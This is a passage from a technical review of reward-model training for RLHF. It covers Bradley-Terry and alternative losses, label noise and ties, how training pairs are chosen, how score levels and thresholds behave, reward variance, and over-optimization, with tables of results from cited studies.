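Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it was small in their data, because both datasets are mostly curated or labeled by people and they had removed pairs with equal ratings. Their ablations don't test this argument, since none varies the amount of label noise. Removing the running average lowered reasoning accuracy to 65.0%, ten points below the ordinary loss, but they attribute this to changes in the overall scale of the distances during training. Two other distance measures, one based on the angle between the hidden states and one on the average hidden state of each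 answer, did no better than the ordinary loss.

NormBT helped about as much on Unified-Feedback, a broad mixture of sources, as on the more carefully selected Skywork pairs, which is the best reassurance available. A direct test would be to reverse the labels of some of the closest pairs and train a model with each loss.

### Why a wrong label pulls hardest on a good model

Suppose a model correctly scores one answer 3 higher than another. A correct label for this pair has an error factor of 0.05 and a reversed label has a factor of 0.95, so one reversed label counteracts about 20 correct ones. A reversed label had less effect earlier in training, when the gap between the two scores was smaller.

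Wrong labels are probably common. If every pair had a right answer and all labelers erred independently at the same rate, the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers would imply that about 16% of labels were wrong. Some of the disagreement must come from differences in taste, so the estimate is rough.

Wrong labels do limited damage if the network can't distinguish them from right ones. With 5% of labels reversed at random, the gradients from correctly labeled and mislabeled pairs balance at a margin of 2.9, so the noise shrinks the margins without changing the order. But a large network can memorize individual pairs, and it is especially likely to memorize mislabeled ones because their gradients are large. To fit such a pair, the network gives weight to whatever accidental feature separates the two answers.

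Experiments suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of random label noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones lowered a reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 84.3% to 75.7%. With entirely random labels, it fell to 53.2%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes runs with 300,000 simulated comparisons, where noise changed 33.6% of the labels. The growth trend the researchers had derived for perfect labels still held, although their theory predicts that it takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

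A different loss could ignore confident mistakes. A loss $\ell$ is symmetric if $\ell(m)+\ell(-m)$ is always the same constant $C$. One example is $\ell(m)=\sigma(-m)$, whose slope shrinks toward zero for badly misranked pairs. If a share $q$ of labels is reversed at random, the expected loss is

$$(1-q)\,\ell(m) + q\,\ell(-m) = (1-2q)\,\ell(m) + qC$$

For any $q$ below one half, the scores that minimize this are the same as without noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) applies this idea to preference data. However, a correctly labeled pair that the model gets badly wrong also loses its influence, even though it may be the pair needed to correct the model.

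Errors that most annotators share are harder to deal with, because collecting more labels repeats them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives a pair less weight when the annotator's choice seems to result from a known bias. This requires a way to detect the bias in the text, so it doesn't help with biases that nobody has identified.

### Label smoothing and margins

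Label smoothing only slightly reduces the gradient from wrongly labeled pairs. With a target of 90% for the chosen answer, the gradient's magnitude becomes $|0.9-\sigma(m)|$. At a margin $m$ of −3, this is 0.85 instead of 0.95. Smoothing has a larger effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, whose margins stop growing at 2.2.

In Xie and colleagues' comparison on Unified-Feedback, smoothing lowered the Gemma model's average from 72.2% to 70.0% and its reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 72.3%. They argue that smoothing further shrinks the gradients from close pairs, which are already small. Combining smoothing with NormBT raised reasoning accuracy to 81.0%, which fits that explanation. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, call smoothing critical for their model GRAM, which reads both answers at once. However, most of GRAM's gain came from its extra training stage, and a model of this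 kind may respond differently to smoothing.

Requiring a wider margin for pairs with a larger rating gap didn't help either. It lowered Xie and colleagues' Gemma average by one point, and they suspect that the model overfitted to noisy ratings.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same Skywork pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and seven alternatives. The Bradley-Terry loss scored 93.8% on RewardBench. Focal loss, which gives misranked pairs even more weight, scored 93.6%, and hinge loss, which gives no weight to pairs once their margin is wide enough, scored 93.3%. These gaps are too small to interpret, since removing some questionable prompts from the data later changed the score by half a point.

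One of the seven losses, pointwise cross-entropy on separate labels, scored only 87.6%. This is a rare comparison of pairwise and pointwise losses that trains the whole network on identical pairs. Most of the drop came from ordinary chat, where accuracy fell from 95.8% to 74.9%. On safety the pointwise loss did better, at 94.0% against 92.0%. In the safety data the chosen answer to a harmful request is always a refusal, which is close to an absolute standard, whereas a rejected chat answer may still be good. Liu, Zeng and colleagues don't describe tuning each loss separately, so better settings might narrow the gap.

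### What a tie can teach

Developers often discard pairs when annotators couldn't tell which response was better. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that Meta's annotators for Llama 3 recorded four strengths of preference, but that training used only the two strongest.

The Bradley-Terry loss can accept a tie as a label of 0.5. The gradient with respect to the margin $m$ between the two scores is then $\sigma(m)-0.5$, so training pulls the scores together, and a tie that the model already scores equally has no effect. If the model has been rewarding length, a tie between a long answer and a short one lowers the weight on length.

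Liu, Pan and colleagues trained two small models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. They used a larger reward model in place of human annotators. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of tied pairs | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

They conclude that some ties improve training, but the evidence is weak because the differences between the first four rows are about as large as the variation between runs. Replacing three quarters of the decided pairs with ties did surprisingly little harm. Ties also made the models much less overconfident.

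Another experiment used the larger model's estimated probabilities to label all pairs. Allowing ties as well as wins and losses raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.7% to 80.2% for the Llama model and from 82.4% to 85.8% for the Gemma model. Finer grades added at most another two points. Part of this gain may come from the larger model's knowledge, because graded labels reveal more of what it has learned. Ties labeled by human annotators might be less informative.

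### Many pairs from one ranking

A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, but they are far from independent, because most of the comparisons follow from the others. The 36 pairs from nine answers could carry 36 bits of information if annotators judged each one separately, but a ranking of the nine carries at most 18.5 bits.

Because of this overlap, InstructGPT's reward model overfitted when its developers shuffled the pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that each answer could then take part in $K-1$ separate updates. With nine answers, one pass over the data was much like training on each answer eight times.

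The remedy was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element and average their losses. The slope for answer $i$ then has a simple form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\Big(W_i - \sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(s_i-s_j)\Big)$$

Here $W_i$ is the number of answers that annotators ranked below answer $i$, and the sum is the number of wins the model predicts for it. The score goes up if the answer won more often than predicted, as a chess player's rating does after a tournament. If all nine scores are equal at the start, the model predicts four wins for each answer. The top answer won eight, so its score rises, and the middle answer won four, so its score doesn't change.

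The developers report much better validation accuracy and loss but give no figures. Grouping the pairs also changed the number of updates and the weight of each prompt, so the improvement may not come entirely from avoiding repetition.

Later evidence on repeated passes over the training data is inconsistent. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model for businesses, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in performance when reward models saw the same data a second time. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues used two passes for their Skywork models, and in one comparison in *RewardBench 2* (2025), eight of the 18 best models had trained for two passes. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias, found no significant fall in accuracy after five passes.

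The learning rate is one possible reason. Cohere's first training stage peaked at a rate 20 times that of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, although it also used larger batches. The choice of measure also matters, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores and can stay level while margins on memorized pairs grow far too wide.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

A pair supplies little gradient once the model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. At a margin of 4, the error factor is 0.018, so it takes about 28 such pairs to supply as much gradient as one pair with equal scores and the same distance between responses.

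Liu, Zeng and colleagues used this when they reduced 378,000 pairs to 80,000. They dropped the ordinary safety pairs because an early version of their reward model already ranked them correctly. They then tried adding safety pairs designed to mislead a model, but this harmed general accuracy more than it improved safety. They solved the problem by keeping only the misleading pairs that the early version had ranked correctly. PRISM's developers similarly excluded misranked steps. Both teams removed the pairs with the largest error factors, which may be mislabeled or conflict with the rest of the data.

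The smaller dataset produced slightly better models. RewardBench accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 92.6% to 93.8% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Further filtering to 66,000 pairs raised the scores to 94.9% and 96.3%. The researchers say they can't tell whether these last gains reflect better judgment or a closer fit to the benchmark.

Cohere trained in two stages. The first used about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabeled by a group of reward models, and the second used about 350,000 better pairs with a lower learning rate. If a pair's human label differed from the reward models' label, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage instead of discarding it.

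A developer can learn a weight for each pair instead of setting such rules by hand. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) calculate how slightly increasing a pair's weight would change the trained model's loss on a small set of trusted examples. They then adjust the weights and retrain. They used 155,577 pairs from the chatbot-comparison site Arena and trusted examples from science, mathematics and programming. The loss on new technical pairs was 0.578, which was 15% lower than with equal weights. The best method that only selected pairs had a loss of 0.619.

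The comparison with equal weights slightly favors the weighted model, because the trusted set contained 6,796 technical pairs that the unweighted model didn't use. The calculation has to cover a long stretch of training, and performance was much worse when it covered only a few steps. A pair's immediate gradient is evidently a poor predictor of its eventual contribution.

### Pairs that teach length and style

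The head's gradient points along $h_c-h_r$, so the head can learn any feature that differs between a pair's answers, whether or not the annotator cared about it. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer is chosen 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. If length were the only feature available to a model, it would fit a 60% win rate by scoring the longer answer 0.4 higher.

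Wang, Donoway and Murfet looked for the training pairs responsible. They sampled many slightly altered versions of a trained reward model's parameters and recorded which pairs' losses rose and fell together with the model's losses on parts of RM-Bench. Giving a pair more weight in training should lower the benchmark losses that move with its own. They then chose weights meant to raise accuracy on the hard part of the benchmark, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and lower it on the easy part, where the right answer has the more elaborate style. They retrained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on the reweighted Skywork data. The last row of the table shows a version with separate targets for each subject.

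| Training | Easy | Matched style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

The model's scores came to depend much less on style, but accuracy on pairs with matched styles hardly changed, so the model didn't get better at distinguishing content. RM-Bench also supplied the targets for the weights, so RewardBench 2 is the more independent test. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell in both cases. The same weights worked for Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters and partly for a Llama model, which suggests that the bias is mainly in the data.

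### Choosing which answers to compare

Developers who are still collecting labels can choose the pairs themselves. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive how much a comparison reveals about the model's weights when the Bradley-Terry model holds. If the true scores differ by $\Delta$ and $g$ is the difference between the two scores' gradients, the information is

$$\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)\; g\,g^\top$$

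The first part of the formula is largest when the answers are equally good, because the verdict is then hardest to predict. The second is largest when the answers affect the weights very differently. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend comparing answers of similar quality but very different gradients. Under this formula, such pairs are the most valuable to label, whereas NormBT gives them less weight.

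The two requirements conflict when answers differ in only one respect. If the score is a single feature times a weight, $g$ is proportional to $\Delta$ and the information is proportional to $\Delta^2\sigma(\Delta)\sigma(-\Delta)$. The information is largest at a gap of 2.4, where the better answer wins 92% of the time, and is about 44 times smaller at a gap of 0.2. Close pairs are informative only if the answers have different strengths that roughly balance. This may explain why Sun and colleagues got poor reward models from pairs of middling answers.

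A result for DPO is consistent with this. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divided a dataset into three groups by the gap between the answers' ratings and trained on 5,000 pairs from each. Training on pairs with larger gaps was faster and produced better language models. The paper still recommends keeping the close pairs and using them after the easier ones.

PILAF's practical method also uses DPO. Half the time, it samples both answers from the current language model. Otherwise, it samples one from a version pushed further from the starting model and one from a version pulled back toward it. In a test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model as the annotator, PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training time. It also ended with a higher reward than ordinary sampling and drifted less from the starting model. The simulated annotator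 followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, as the theory requires, and the experiment didn't measure the accuracy of a separate reward model.

The way developers pick pairs can change the scores that a perfectly trained model would learn. Suppose the chosen answer is always the best of $N$ samples and the rejected answer is one additional random sample. The Bradley-Terry loss then gives an answer at the 90th percentile a lead of $(N-1)\log(0.9/0.5)$ over the median answer, which is 1.8 for $N=4$ and 8.8 for $N=16$, however small the real difference in quality. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyzes this effect in general and shows that the margin between two answers grows faster with $N$ when more of the sampled answers fall between them. A developer can therefore widen the margins that matter most, such as those between correct solutions and near misses, by changing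 which model writes the candidates or by filtering them.

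## Evidence from use: selection, reinforcement learning and filtering

A pairwise loss stays the same if all the scores for one prompt rise or fall by the same amount. Developers can still use the scores to choose among answers to that prompt, since this requires only score differences, but deciding whether an answer is good enough to keep also requires the absolute scores to be meaningful.

### Uses that need only differences

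Suppose two reward models give the scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y)+b(x)$, where $b(x)$ is any function of the prompt alone. They have the same pairwise loss because $b(x)$ cancels in the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

In best-of-N selection, $b(x)$ raises all N scores equally, so the same answer stays on top.

Reinforcement learning usually maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, average the following objective over the training prompts:

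$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far apart their probabilities are, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding $b(x)$ to the score adds $b(x)$ to the objective whatever $\pi$ is, so the best $\pi$ stays the same. The solution has a known form:

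$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\lambda}}$$

The constant multiplies the top and the bottom by $e^{b(x)/\lambda}$ and cancels.

GRPO and similar algorithms train on each answer's advantage, its score minus the average for the $G$ answers sampled for the same prompt:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

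The constant appears in both terms, so it cancels here too. It doesn't change the group's standard deviation either, by which GRPO then divides.

With only one answer per prompt, the constant $b(x)$ adds the term $b(x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ to each update. This term averages to zero over answers because their probabilities sum to one, so it adds noise without changing the average direction. PPO reduces this noise by training another network to predict the expected score for each prompt, but that network first has to learn $b(x)$.

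Changing the scale has different effects from changing the level, as the next table shows.

| Use | Adding a constant for each prompt | Doubling every score |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | No effect | No effect |
| Best policy under a KL penalty | No effect | Same as halving the penalty |
| Score minus group average | No effect | Advantages double |
| The same, divided by the group's standard deviation | No effect | No effect |
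| Weighted sum with another reward, within a prompt | No effect | The other reward counts half as much |
| Ranking answers to different prompts | Order can change | No effect |
| Accepting answers above a fixed threshold | Different answers pass | Different answers pass |

Adding a constant to one reward for every response to a prompt doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks those responses, but it may change the ranking when rewards are combined in other ways. For example, if a developer uses the lower of a helpfulness score and a safety score, adding 3 to every helpfulness score for a prompt could make the safety score the lower one for every response, so that only safety affects the ranking.

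### A threshold that fails

Nie and colleagues use a threshold when they build fine-tuning data for Meta's chat characters. A language model writes several answers to each user prompt, and the highest-scoring one enters the dataset only if its score reaches a preset value. The threshold is unreliable because it depends on the absolute score, whereas picking the highest-scoring answer depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare.

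Suppose a developer has three answers to a recipe prompt, three to a tax prompt, and a score threshold of 1. Model B's scores match Model A's, except that they are 1 higher for the recipe answers and 1 lower for the tax answers.

| | Recipe scores | Tax scores | Answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1.5, −0.2, 0.5 | −0.5, 0.8, 1.6 | Best tax answer |
| Model B | −0.5, 0.8, 1.5 | −1.5, −0.2, 0.6 | Best recipe answer |

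The models have the same margins, loss and accuracy within each prompt, but the datasets they produce do not overlap. Keeping the top tenth of all answers, regardless of prompt, would cause the same problem.

Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they looked for difficult prompts by a common method, picking those whose answers had the lowest average scores. Their reward model gave systematically lower scores in longer conversations, so the method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. They attribute the low scores to style and length, although answers late in a long conversation may also be worse. They switched to prompts whose answers had widely varying scores. A constant added to all of a prompt's scores doesn't affect that variation, but it does affect their threshold for fine-tuning data, which should therefore favor short conversations.

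One remedy is to center the scores within each prompt by sampling several answers from the starting model and subtracting their average score, which removes $b(x)$ exactly. A score of zero then means "as good as the starting model's typical answer to this prompt". But if every answer to a prompt is bad, the least bad one still gets a positive score. An absolute standard requires some absolute labels, such as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" for a sample of answers from each topic.

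Comparisons between prompts can also constrain their score levels relative to each other. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* proposes CrossPairs, in which one image comes with a correct and an incorrect description. Training raises the image's score under the correct description relative to its score under the incorrect one, so the two prompts' constants no longer cancel. CrossPairs made up about 24% of the training pairs, and the rest were ordinary preferences between two images. Because the descriptions in a CrossPair are nearly identical, differing for instance by one in the number of objects, the relative levels for unrelated prompts still depend on how the network generalizes. The paper uses CrossPairs to teach the model to check image content, and its experiments don't test thresholds.

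### The scale of the scores

A reward model is calibrated on pairs if people prefer the higher-scoring answer as often as the difference between the two scores predicts. Because this calibration depends only on differences, a model can be perfectly calibrated and still assign arbitrary absolute scores.

Accuracy gives a rough idea of how wide the margins should be. In an experiment by Nie and colleagues, three annotators judged each pair of answers. Scalar reward models agreed with about 71% of the unanimous verdicts but only 59% to 60% of verdicts from a randomly chosen annotator. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so when predicting a random annotator's verdict, these models should give the answer they favor a probability of about 60% on average. If that probability were the same for every pair, the margin would be only 0.4. Much wider margins would mean that the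 model is overconfident about individual verdicts.

The Bradley-Terry loss tends to push margins beyond this point once a network begins to memorize its training pairs. A developer can correct the average overconfidence afterwards by dividing all scores by a constant chosen on held-out pairs. This leaves the ranking and accuracy unchanged, but it doesn't fix the scores' absolute levels.

On a bounded scale, the same pressure drives scores to the ends. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write scores from 0 to 10 for generated images. They first used reinforcement learning with a reward, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, that kept growing as the gap between the preferred and rejected images widened. Scores for preferred images rose steadily and those for rejected images fell, so the distinction between good and excellent images shrank even though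 the order was right. When they replaced the reward with one that stops growing once the gap reaches a set margin, the scores stayed more evenly spread. Their model writes its scores and learns by reinforcement learning, so the result is only indirect evidence about scalar heads trained by gradient descent.

The level of the scores can also affect the scale of the advantages during reinforcement learning. For several image generators, Bai and colleagues divided the advantages by a global standard deviation rather than a separate one for each prompt. Differences between the prompts' constants inflate a global standard deviation if it is computed from raw scores. With a standard deviation of 1 within prompts and 3 between their constants, the global standard deviation is about 3.2, and every advantage shrinks to roughly a third of its intended size.

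### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy on preference pairs is the usual measure of a reward model, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap between the two scores. Razin and colleagues show why this gap matters for reinforcement learning. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores across answers that the language model is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled answers, so it doesn't depend on $b(x)$.

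Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient of the expected score for a prompt is the average of $(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi$, where $\bar r$ is the mean score. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\big\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}$$

If the reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, the gradient is tiny, even if the model ranks them perfectly. Razin and colleagues prove that the gradient can't recover quickly during training either. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the initial reward variance averaged over prompts. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger.

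They also prove that a language model can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate reward model and quickly from one that misorders almost every pair. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one good answer far higher than the rest, and the language model soon learns to write that answer. The result assumes a simplified language model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. It does not carry over to best-of-N selection, for which a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

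To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five scalar reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the share of training pairs that came from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they were going to improve. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept the scores in the same order but made the gaps between them smaller. All the scores in the table are on a common scale.

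| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward improved the language model much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. This advantage disappeared with longer training, because the true reward leveled off sooner with the reward model and could start to fall.

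After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, and the negative correlations are largely due to the one with artificially compressed reward. The other five reward models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on Pythia's answers, so their results can't separate the effects of the two. Those results do show that accuracy on another model's answers can be misleading.

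The reinforcement learning algorithm was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average score of the other sampled answers but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which should offset part of the harm from small gaps between scores.

Bai and colleagues trained the same image editor with their own 9-billion-parameter reward model and with EditScore, which has 72 billion parameters. By step 300, the standard deviation of the scores within a group had fallen by 14.9% with their model and by 50.5% with EditScore. The resulting editors scored nearly the same, with 4.52 and 4.51 on one benchmark and 8.33 and 8.31 on another, so keeping more variation evidently brought little extra benefit there.

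Razin and colleagues also tried four public reward models on several language models from the Pythia and Llama families. The best reward model depended on the language model. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance every time and produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for that increase to carry over to the true reward.

### Benchmark scores and trained language models

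In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released over 40,000 human preference judgments and reward models trained on them. The reward models output a scalar and were trained with the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which gives strong preferences more weight. One was trained on English data on general topics, science and programming, and another on data in 13 other languages. The researchers then used these two and NVIDIA's earlier reward model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with RLOO. The last two columns of the table give the resulting language models' scores.

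| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.9% | 73.7% | 87.0 | 60.0 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Earlier NVIDIA model | 70.7% | 66.9% | 80.7 | 58.9 |
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 62.4 | 52.5 |

The multilingual reward model was the most accurate on RM-Bench, but training with it produced the weakest of the three language models. The earlier reward model was almost 12 points less accurate, yet training with it produced a better language model. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward model accuracy, because each run used prompts from its own reward model's training data.

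The results may also partly reflect bias in the judges, which were language models. Lengthening the wrong answers on RM-Bench cut the English reward model's accuracy from 84.6% to 59.8%, but the multilingual model's only from 84.7% to 78.3%. If the judges were also biased toward longer answers, this would favor a language model trained with the English reward model on Arena Hard, even though the multilingual model's resistance to length is desirable in a reward model.

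In image generation, too, reward models with similar accuracy gave different results. On a standard test set, the CrossPairs model agreed with 66.3% of human preferences, and HPSv3, an earlier reward model trained on far more preference pairs, agreed with 66.8%. But CrossPairs was better at choosing images for prompts that specify objects, colors, positions and numbers. When choosing the best of 50 images, it was correct 64.5% of the time with one image generator and 78.1% with another, while the best competing reward models reached 62.4% and 75.7%. Average accuracy on preference pairs evidently did not reveal a weakness in checking an image's content, because a model can predict many human preferences from the look of an image alone.

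### When the language model outruns the reward model

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on, and reinforcement learning changes the answers it scores. Over-optimization occurs when the score keeps rising while their real quality stalls or falls.

Nie and colleagues compared each new version of their language model with the current one in week-long randomized tests, in a product with millions of users. Version 11 raised the depth of engagement (how much active users engaged) by 18.2%, but version 12 lowered it by 2.9%. A reward model trained on conversations with the public had scored version 12's answers higher in 70.7% of comparisons, a larger share than for any successful version. Another reward model, trained on conversations from internal testing, had scored them higher in only 43.7%. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

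The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. This limit comes from a few versions of one product, so it may not apply elsewhere. A win rate compares two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt's constant can't distort it.

Their figures also show how quickly a reward model can become outdated. A model trained on preferences collected up to September 23, 2024 was right on 72.5% of comparisons from that batch, but on 56% to 58% from the next three. In live chats between annotators and the characters, it was right on 60.8% of the September comparisons and 50% to 51% of the later ones, hardly better than guessing. Retraining with each new batch restored most of the lost accuracy.

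The team also trained pointwise classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up. They found these unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, partly because the share of positive reactions varied a lot between kinds of conversation. A classifier could therefore do well by recognizing the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the answer. This is a practical example of the prompt-only baseline in Lee and colleagues' theory. A pairwise loss on answers to the same prompt would have removed this baseline, but not the other biases the team found, such as users' habit of reacting at the end of a chat, when the character is saying something flattering.

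### Reading both answers at once

A joint comparison model can compare two answers directly, which should make it more accurate than a model that scores them separately. In Nie and colleagues' experiment with three annotators per pair, joint models matched about 72% to 73% of the unanimous verdicts, 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points more than scalar models trained on the same labels.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in a narrower task in *ReinDriveGen*. Their system generates videos of rare traffic situations, and its reward model judges how realistic the vehicles look. They made preference pairs without human annotators by generating the same scene with more or less guidance about its geometry, since less guidance produced worse-looking vehicles. The joint model chose the better image in 95% of test pairs and the scalar model in 91%.

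Both models used the same frozen image backbone, but the scalar model was at a disadvantage because its output was limited to between 0 and 1. Its margin could therefore never exceed 1, nor its predicted probability 73%, so pairs it had already ordered correctly kept changing its weights throughout training. The labels also came from only three levels of guidance, which a scalar can represent perfectly, so the gap can't be due to cyclical preferences.

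Zhang and colleagues also used each model as the reward for reinforcement learning in five driving situations. They report that training with the joint model produced better vehicles, but their only evidence is example images. The rewards also differed in form, because they used the scalar model's raw score directly but scored each video under the joint model by the share of comparisons it won against the 15 others in its group. In their training loss, a reward near 1 pulls the generator toward a video and a reward near 0 pushes it away. If all 16 videos had a raw score of 0.9, training would pull the generator toward all of them, so the absolute level of the scores matters here. Converting the scalar scores to win rates within the group would make the comparison fairer.

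A joint model's verdict may depend on which answer comes first, a problem that separate scoring avoids. Bai and colleagues asked general-purpose models to compare pairs of images, then repeated the question with the images swapped.

| Model | Average accuracy | Verdict changed after swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.0% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.8% | 25.5% |

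Random guessing would change the verdict half the time when the images are swapped. Each pair whose verdict changes counts as half right in the average, so accuracy on the remaining pairs is about 71% for both Qwen3-VL-8B and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The larger model therefore did better mostly because its verdicts changed less often. None of the three models was trained specifically to compare, and such training can reduce the effect. Nie and colleagues put the better answer in a random position during training. Zhang and colleagues removed the effect altogether by running their comparison in both orders and subtracting one output from the other, so that swapping the images exactly reverses the verdict.

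The extra computation is harder to avoid, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. For the groups of 24 that Bai and colleagues use with their image generators, comparing every pair would take 276 evaluations, or 552 in both orders, against 24 for separate scores. Comparing each answer with one reference answer takes fewer evaluations, but the reward then depends on the choice of reference. ReinDriveGen reduces computation in another way. Its backbone processes each image separately, so a group of 16 needs only 16 passes through the large network, and only a small network runs for every pair. A language model that reads both answers together can't save computation this way.

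Nie and colleagues use scalar scores to guide reinforcement learning, which needs many judgments, and use both the scalar and joint models to evaluate the finished versions of the language model. The joint model is a partial check on over-optimization, because the language model wasn't trained to raise the joint model's score. But the two reward models share preference data and starting weights, so they may make some of the same errors.

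Seven of the eight publicly released versions increased engagement, and each of the three reward models in the *HelpSteer3-Preference* experiment improved the language model trained with it. Scalar heads with a pairwise loss are therefore practical at large scale. Their adoption doesn't show that they are better than the alternatives, because the randomized tests compared whole versions of a product, not a scalar reward with a joint or pointwise one.
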